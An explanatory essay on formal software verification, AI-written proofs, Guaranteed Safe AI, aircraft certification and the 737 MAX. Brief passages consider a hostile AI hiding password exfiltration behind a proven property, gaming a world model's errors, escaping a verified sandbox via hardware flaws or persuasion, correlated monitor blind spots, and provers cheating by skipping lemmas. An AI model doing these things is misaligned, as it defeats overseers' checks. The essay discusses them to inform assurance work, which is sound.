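The theorem guarantees only what the specification states. The abstract specification let the kernel run any program that was ready, or none at all, so a kernel that always sat idle would have satisfied this part of it. The executable specification ruled this out by spelling out the priorities. Klein and colleagues concede that the kernel may have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", but argue that people can check the abstract specification more easily than the C code because it is a third the length and uses simpler concepts.

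Testing and use by student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its main verification began. The verification found another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because much of the existing proof relied on facts that the feature made false.

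In 2009 the researchers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct, and left the 1,200 lines of boot code, which start the kernel, out of the proof. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still lists assembly code, boot code and hardware among its assumptions. The proofs also don't cover timing attacks.

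The assumption that the hardware works correctly has failed in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The seL4 developers had to add a workaround to their Intel version, although the kernel's code met its specification.

### Tests of verified software

If proofs work, testers should find fewer bugs in verified code, and the bugs they do find should lie outside what the proof covers. Two studies have examined this.

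In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two translations of the same program gave different answers, at least one was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

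CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. The researchers found wrong-code errors in an early version, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, the researchers found no more in about six years of processor time. Another problem came from the model of the machine, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one PowerPC instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that exceeded the limit. A later tool rejected them.

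In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. The developers of one system had assumed that the network would not deliver a message twice, and the system could return inconsistent data if it did. A bug in one of the verification tools could make the tool accept an incorrect program.

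Both studies support the proofs, since the testers found no mistakes in the parts that the proofs covered. But users of the distributed systems still faced crashes and wrong answers, because the proofs covered only part of each system.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, few projects could afford such proofs. CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make such proofs far cheaper. Language models make things up, but this does little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

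*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI system that, without human help, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, an expert-written library for reasoning about programs. The software around the model rejects two obvious ways of cheating: using a command that accepts a statement without proof, and silently dropping a difficult lemma.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, with a company called Theorem. It builds on fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. *Pre-QED* (2026) sets out the procedure:

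1. Take an open-source library and its existing fuzz test, a short program that passes an input to the library.
2. Compile both into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
3. Combine this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and with the requirement that it never crash. Software does this automatically, so nobody writes the specification by hand.
4. Have Claude write a proof for the proof checker Rocq, which accepts or rejects it.

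EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 test programs across 123 libraries. The proofs show that, for every input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The result holds for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on the modelled processor and operating system. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so ordinary fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

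The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to change a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version.

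Most of these proofs establish much less than seL4's, so the comparison with 20 person-years makes the new method look better than it is. A picture decoder that turned every photograph black would never crash, so it would satisfy the specification unless the fuzz test checked the picture. *Pre-QED* also shows that such a proof covers only one way of using the library and can hold even if the library has bugs. For example, if the test never calls the function that resizes a picture, the proof does not cover that function.

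The project also produced some stronger results. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. The choice of processor also matters less than it did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, the processor type in most servers and many laptops.

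One of the worst problems with certification is that a security patch leaves customers running a version nobody has examined. Developers could avoid this by shipping a new proof with each patch, if an AI can redo the proof overnight.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, also has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

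For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would contain the physics of power lines, with ranges for demand and weather. The specification would limit voltages and the load on each line. Since the weather is uncertain, the certificate might show only that the chance of breaking a limit is below some small number *ε*.

This guarantee holds inside the model. Let *δ* be the largest error the world model makes about the probability of any outcome of the AI's chosen plan. Then

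chance of breaking a limit in reality ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a million but the model's error *δ* is up to one in a thousand, the real guarantee is only about one in a thousand. A better proof can reduce *ε* but not *δ*, and a capable AI may increase *δ*. If the AI searches thousands of plans for one that passes, it may find one that passes only because of a mistake in the model.

Dalrymple has led a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop the idea. The programme was meant to fund mathematical tools for writing models and specifications, a laboratory to train AI systems that use them, and trials in areas such as energy. By late 2025 ARIA had dropped the plan for the laboratory because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and was concentrating on the tools. This change looks sensible now that commercial models can write the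 proofs.

### Objections to verifying AI

Nobody knows how to specify harm in general. A voltage limit is easy to write down, but a general assistant can harm people through bad advice, manipulation or a plan with side effects that nobody listed. If the specification omits a harmful outcome, that outcome does not count as a failure, however likely it is.

The world model is a separate problem. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people most want to rule out depend on biology and human behaviour. No one can predict from first principles what a new molecule will do in a human body, or measure the body in enough detail to try. Supporters of the proposal reply that the model can include uncertainty, such as a range of possible effects. But if the ranges are wide enough to be safe, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

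Large neural networks are also far beyond existing verification methods. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved several properties, such as which advice a network gives when another aircraft is far away, and found a case that violated another property. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, whereas a large language model contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Even a proof about a small network can miss a detail of the computer that runs it. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard fooled verified networks by exploiting rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the verifiers had ignored.

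One answer is to verify what the AI produces rather than the AI itself. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, people can use the program without knowing the model's motives, as long as the specification rules out everything they fear. Proving only that a library never crashes, for example, would not stop a hostile model from making it secretly send out users' passwords. This method suits software, chip designs and perhaps the control of a power grid, but not most of what people ask an assistant to do, because they can't formally specify a good answer.

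Developers can also verify the software that confines an AI. A kernel like seL4 can block a program from files and networks it has no permission to use. The seL4 proof covers malicious programs, so it also applies to a program that an AI controls. But the AI could still exploit a hardware flaw or persuade someone to grant it more access.

### Errors in AI-written specifications

Verifying more ambitious systems would require many more specifications and models, and people will want AI to write those too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that AI writes them much less reliably than it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but most of their figures come from academic studies.

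In one benchmark, AI systems wrote formal models of existing software. The models scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. When one team asked Claude to model a database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the database's algorithm. That version passed every check but had little to do with the actual program.

Mistakes in specifications can be just as hard to see. Researchers gave an AI the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI translated the statement into formal language but added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The checker's software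 accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem the paper claimed. The checker had confirmed a different statement in those cases, which doesn't mean the papers' theorems are false.

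People can manage this problem when the definitions are short. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a processor design for which AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The researchers read about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents also found a mistake in a specification and suggested the right correction.

Proofs that take little work to produce can therefore show that a program meets its written specification, a task that took 20 person-years for seL4. They don't show that the specification captures what people want or that the model used in the proof matches the world. Experts can settle most of this for a processor by reading a few hundred lines, but nobody has yet written the definition of acceptable behaviour they would need to read for a general-purpose AI.

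## How an aircraft design is approved before it carries passengers

To get a design approved, an aircraft manufacturer must work out how each system could fail and persuade the regulator that the failure would be rare enough or its consequences tolerable. Regulators cannot ask for proof that the design meets a formal specification of a safe airliner, because nobody has written such a specification.

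### From application to certificate

In the United States, Part 21 of the aviation regulations governs how the FAA approves a design, and Part 25 sets the standards for large airliners. Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, describes up to eight phases, which come down to four main steps:

1. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules apply, normally those in force on the date of application. If the design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
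2. They agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule. It might use calculations, laboratory tests, flight tests or a comparison with an aircraft already in service.
3. The manufacturer does this work, and the FAA reviews the results and flies the aircraft. Some of the reviewers are the manufacturer's own employees, to whom the FAA has delegated authority.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design.

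A manufacturer can also amend an old certificate, and then it mostly has to justify what has changed. Boeing certified the 737 MAX this way, under a certificate from 1967.

Approval can still take years. The aviation journalist Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* that the MAX 7, the smallest MAX, received its certificate in August 2026 after more than eight years. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wants a faster process and worries about falling behind China. In June the FAA proposed writing its most frequent exemptions and special conditions into the rules, so that it would not have to negotiate them for each aircraft.

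### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures, about one per billion flight hours, goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA gives the history in its current guidance, advisory circular 25.1309-1B. British regulators began with a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

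10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

Regulators assumed that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions because adding up the probabilities of all of them had proved impractical. If an aircraft instead had 1,000, each exactly at the probability limit, system failures alone would cause one accident per million flight hours, which was the original estimate for all causes combined.

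The derivation is therefore a weak reason to trust the number. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says the number is not a target for the accident rate.

### Classifying the hazards

Before engineers calculate any probabilities, they list every function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The FAA sorts the answers by severity.

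| Class | Typical effect | Highest accepted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | about 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 |

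A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely. A condition's class determines how much analysis engineers have to do, so a mistake in classification affects everything that follows. The FAA acknowledges that classification is a matter of judgement.

### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts from a dangerous outcome and works down to the failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft has two computers that can move its elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, and that losing both is catastrophic. Each computer fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight is

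10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10,

which is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that both computers draw power from one supply, which fails once in ten million hours. Either event is enough to lose the elevators, so the probabilities add:

10^-10 + 10^-7 ≈ 10^-7.

The design now exceeds the limit by a factor of 100, and a third computer on the same supply would not help. The FAA would reject the design even if it met the limit, because a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

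A hidden failure also makes the calculation wrong. Suppose one computer is a backup that can fail without triggering a warning, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, there is a 1% chance that it has already failed, so the chance of losing both computers in the next hour is about 10^-7. Mechanics would have to check the backup every ten hours to reduce this to 10^-9. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to frequent inspections.

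To find shared causes of failure, engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone and check what a leak or a chafed cable could damage nearby. They trace the effects of outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and check whether one design or maintenance error could disable several systems. In 1989 a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 110 people died. The crew had no procedure to follow because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

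AI developers face the same problem when they add layers of monitoring. If the monitors are copies of one model, they will probably miss many of the same acts of sabotage.

### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can count how often pumps wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in the program. A program with a mistake fails whenever the triggering circumstances arise, and so does every copy. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if its four main generator control units had run continuously for 248 days, because a counter in their software would overflow and shut them down. Having four units gave no protection if they had started together, since all four ran the same program and would shut down at the same time.

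Nobody can test a complex program on every possible input, and testing would take far too long to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned set of checks for mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The usual standard for software, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and sets five levels according to the worst effect the software could have.

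| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Programmers must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

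The coverage rule for Level A has the forbidding name of modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or its flaps are set for landing. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Gear up | Low | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

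Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. Each change reverses the result, which shows that every condition affects it. At Level B, programmers could stop after tests 1 and 2, even though those two tests would not expose a program that ignored the flaps. For a decision with ten conditions, this method needs about 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

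Like a formal proof, full coverage cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Evidence that the software process works

The best evidence that the standard works is the service record. In 2011 the computer scientist John Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal crash of a commercial aircraft to its software, though there had been worrying incidents. That record is impressive after decades of flying with software in critical roles, but it doesn't show how much the standard contributed. The aircraft also relied on backup systems, trained pilots and experienced engineers, and there is no comparable fleet whose software was developed without the standard.

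More direct evidence is less encouraging. Around 2000, British analysts re-examined software for the C-130J, a military transport. The software had already gone through an earlier version of the standard, but the analysts found errors that affected safety, and no discernible difference in quality between Levels A and B. This was one aircraft, but it suggests the extra work at Level A may improve quality less than its cost implies.

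Some of the worst incidents began with software that correctly implemented a flawed design. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three sensor units had sent data with false spikes, and the flight computers' filter could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The 737 MAX also had this kind of design flaw, which killed 346 people.

### The approval of the 737 MAX

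The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tend to push the nose up. To meet the handling rules, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically moves the horizontal tail to lower the nose. In the original plan, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. It could then repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees, based on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

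Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds, as they would for any other runaway stabiliser. For a major failure, a rate of 10^-5 per hour was acceptable and the ban on single failures did not apply, so Boeing could rely on one sensor without a detailed fault tree.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In real flights, a false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018. The FAA let the type keep flying, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed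 in March 2019.

### Who failed to catch the mistake

The FAA delegates much of its work to a unit inside Boeing whose members act with FAA authority but remain Boeing employees. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked NASA and regulators from several countries to examine how the aircraft had been approved. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work on it. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details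 given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had called the result "catastrophic". Some of Boeing's delegated staff knew of this and did not tell the FAA.

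In January 2020 a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary dissented, defending delegation and calling the certification system effective. It cited American aviation's safety record, which was excellent. But a good average record is weak evidence that reviewers will catch a new kind of mistake.

The approval process failed at hazard classification. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, as its own pilot had described it, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design with one sensor, even without a better probability calculation. Boeing also failed to reconsider the classification properly when it made MCAS more powerful, and the FAA did not know enough to object.

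### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the members of delegated units and check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems. The law also penalises managers who interfere with delegated staff.

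Under the 2024 circular, which implements part of this law, manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times, consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and confirm complex cases in a simulator or in flight if necessary. The law has therefore improved the evidence for assumptions about pilots, but those assumptions are still needed.

A recent case shows how much still depends on pilots. In October 2026 the FAA decided that a navigation software fault need not delay approval of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, because pilots remain in control when it occurs (Ryan 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). That may well be right, since a navigation fault does not necessarily move any controls. However, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, the airline WestJet told Boeing about the fault after a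 test flight in November 2024, and Boeing did not tell other customers for nearly two years.

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 received its certificate later that month, which triggered safety requirements that Congress had set in 2022 for the whole MAX fleet. These include an additional source of data on the wing's angle, calculated from other instruments.

The FAA has also returned some authority to Boeing. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that since July Boeing's delegated unit can again issue the certificates for all newly built MAX and 787 aircraft. For eight months the FAA had compared the unit's results with those of its own inspectors and found them similar. This is a sensible test of delegation, though Boeing's staff presumably knew about it. The comparison covered whether aircraft match the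 approved design, but MCAS was a flaw in the design.

### Machine learning on board

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. In a neural network trained to recognise runways, no line of code describes what a runway looks like. Test coverage is also much less informative, because the network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every picture, so a few pictures could exercise all the code while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

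The European Union's aviation safety agency is writing rules for such systems. EASA (2026) described its approach to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. It wants evidence that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, that the system performs well on new data, and that somebody will monitor it in service. It sorts uses into four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision.
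- **Level 1:** it assists a person, for example by comparing options for a pilot.
- **Level 2:** it works with a person and can take decisions or actions under that person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA's first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to systems that learn from fixed collections of data, labelled or unlabelled. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The proposal therefore excludes commercial language models, which are generative and usually trained in part by reinforcement learning.

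The rules are not yet final. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A further proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present, but the draft does not give manufacturers an approved route.

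EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust an AI too much or too little. Regulators should ask whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong. Nobody answered that question properly for MCAS, even though it was far simpler than a neural network.

The FAA has moved more slowly on its own rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and proposes starting with low-risk applications. It does not give manufacturers a standard they can certify against.

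Both agencies are also interested in using AI for certification. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in November that the agency was exploring its use in certifying new kinds of aircraft, as Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford*. EASA sensibly suggests that an AI tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but that if they rely on the output unchecked, the tool should have to pass an examination strict enough for the risk.

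## How accident records and repairs in service keep aircraft safe

A type certificate rests on predictions about how parts will fail and how crews will react, and some of those predictions turn out to be wrong once the aircraft is in regular service. For as long as the type flies, manufacturers, airlines and regulators must therefore report defects, work out how dangerous they are, and repair the design. These duties are called continued airworthiness. The accident record is the best public evidence of how well approval and repair work together.

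### The record in 2025

The airline association IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 85, partly because it includes flights on which someone was seriously injured but the aircraft had little damage. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36, but covers only larger jets and leaves out those built in China and the former Soviet Union.

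| Source | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 1.32 | 8 | 0.21 | 394 on board, 35 others |
| ICAO | 2.2 | 4 | 0.11 | 387 |
| Boeing | 1.1 | 3 | 0.09 | 67 on board, 16 others |

Most of the gap in deaths comes from one crash. On 12 June 2025 Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost power just after take-off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, or 67% of ICAO's total for the year according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing's count leaves out any accident whose cause is still undetermined. Including Air India 171 would raise that count to four fatal accidents and 308 deaths on board. Boeing's comparison of aircraft types still shows no 787 destroyed in an accident, which is misleading to anyone who does not read the definitions.

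The long-term trend is much clearer than any single year. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a scheduled flight, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
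| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying has become about twice as safe every decade, and MIT News reports that passengers in 2018–2022 were about 39 times safer than in 1968–1977.

### Why one year says little

In 2017 airlines carried four billion passengers on scheduled flights, and accidents killed seven of them. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, warned against concluding from this that the old differences in safety between countries had disappeared. The number of deaths has since varied widely. ICAO (2025) reported 72 in 2023 and 296 in 2024.

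Fatal accidents are now so rare that most of the variation in their number from year to year is chance. IATA's five-year average is six a year. If accidents occur independently at that rate, a year will have between two and ten about 94% of the time, so the rise from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025 is no evidence that flying became more dangerous. Deaths vary even more, because a fatal accident may kill one person or several hundred.

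IATA reduces this second kind of noise with fatality risk, a measure that weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, regardless of aircraft size. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) shows that yearly values still ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 per million flights over the past decade. The five-year average has stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 since 2019. This could be a pause in the long improvement or the end of it, and it will take several more years to tell.

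A global average also doesn't show how much accident rates differ between regions. IATA's five-year accident rate is 9.37 per million flights for African airlines and 0.18 for North Asian ones. A dangerous new aircraft type can also have little effect on the average at first, because it makes up a small part of all traffic. When a briefing for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) noted that one passenger had been killed in more than 90 million US airline flights over a decade, the 737 MAX had already crashed twice abroad.

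### The Comet

Investigators learned much about how to study a crash from the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of, but they had not found the real one. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21.

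Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate. The navy raised much of the first aircraft from the seabed, and engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough pieced it together. They put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of an opening. The recovered wreckage had a fatigue crack at a similar place in the roof.

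De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had withstood about 18,000 cycles of pressure. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The test section lasted longer because engineers had first loaded it to twice its working pressure to check its strength, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracking. The section was therefore tougher than any Comet that carried passengers, but engineers discovered this only when they re-examined the test after studying the wreckage.

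A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, but by then rival manufacturers had learned the same lesson without losing any aircraft. The crash investigators had no recordings of the flights. David Warren, an Australian scientist who took part in discussions of the crashes, later built an early flight recorder.

### From a defect to a compulsory repair

Today most repairs begin with a report made well before a crash. Manufacturers in the United States must tell the FAA about certain failures, such as fires, within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. Airlines also file reports.

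Reports of human error are harder to get, because the person who knows about the mistake is usually the one who made it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

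Under an international treaty, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

This part of the system works less well than its reputation suggests. Countries should publish a final report within a year if they can, but IATA found that they had completed reports as the treaty requires for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%. India's investigation of flight 171 is also late. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 13 months after the crash, the government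 told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches. The government has also asked the Supreme Court for another two to three weeks to finish the report, according to Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash*. If the 787 had a hidden fault, airlines would have been flying with it throughout the investigation.

When the FAA decides that a defect makes an aircraft type unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive lists the affected aircraft, the inspection or repair, and the deadline, and no US operator may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. Other countries usually adopt the same directive. The DC-10 shows why compliance has to be compulsory. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The head of the FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary notices to airlines.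 In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received the full repair lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Regulators can issue a directive within days of a crash. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during take-off in Louisville. Four days later, the FAA barred MD-11s from flying until mechanics had inspected them. But defect reports help only if somebody judges them correctly. The NTSB found that Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four failures of an engine-mount bearing, on three aircraft, and had concluded that they did not endanger a flight. That warning did not lead to a compulsory repair, and investigators found the same part broken in the wreckage.

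### The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX

The FAA had to make such a judgement after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018. It issued an emergency directive on 7 November and finished a formal risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. In the analysis, it estimated that the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected MCAS, the automatic function that had pushed the aircraft's nose down.

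The FAA's method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, multiplies a few estimates together. In its simplest form,

expected accidents = *H* × *F* × *C*.

*H* is the hours the fleet will still fly, *F* is how often the defect will appear per hour, and *C* is the chance that it then causes a fatal accident. The FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, although Boeing had delivered only a few hundred. ProgramBusiness's *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives the fleet's life as 30 to 45 years.

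Suppose each of those aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 35 years. *H* is then about 500 million hours, and 15 accidents is one per 34 million hours. That is about 30 times the rate the FAA accepts for a catastrophic failure. *C* depends mostly on the pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews out of 100 to follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. If one crew in 100 failed, one accident per 34 million hours would mean the defect appeared about once every 340,000 hours.

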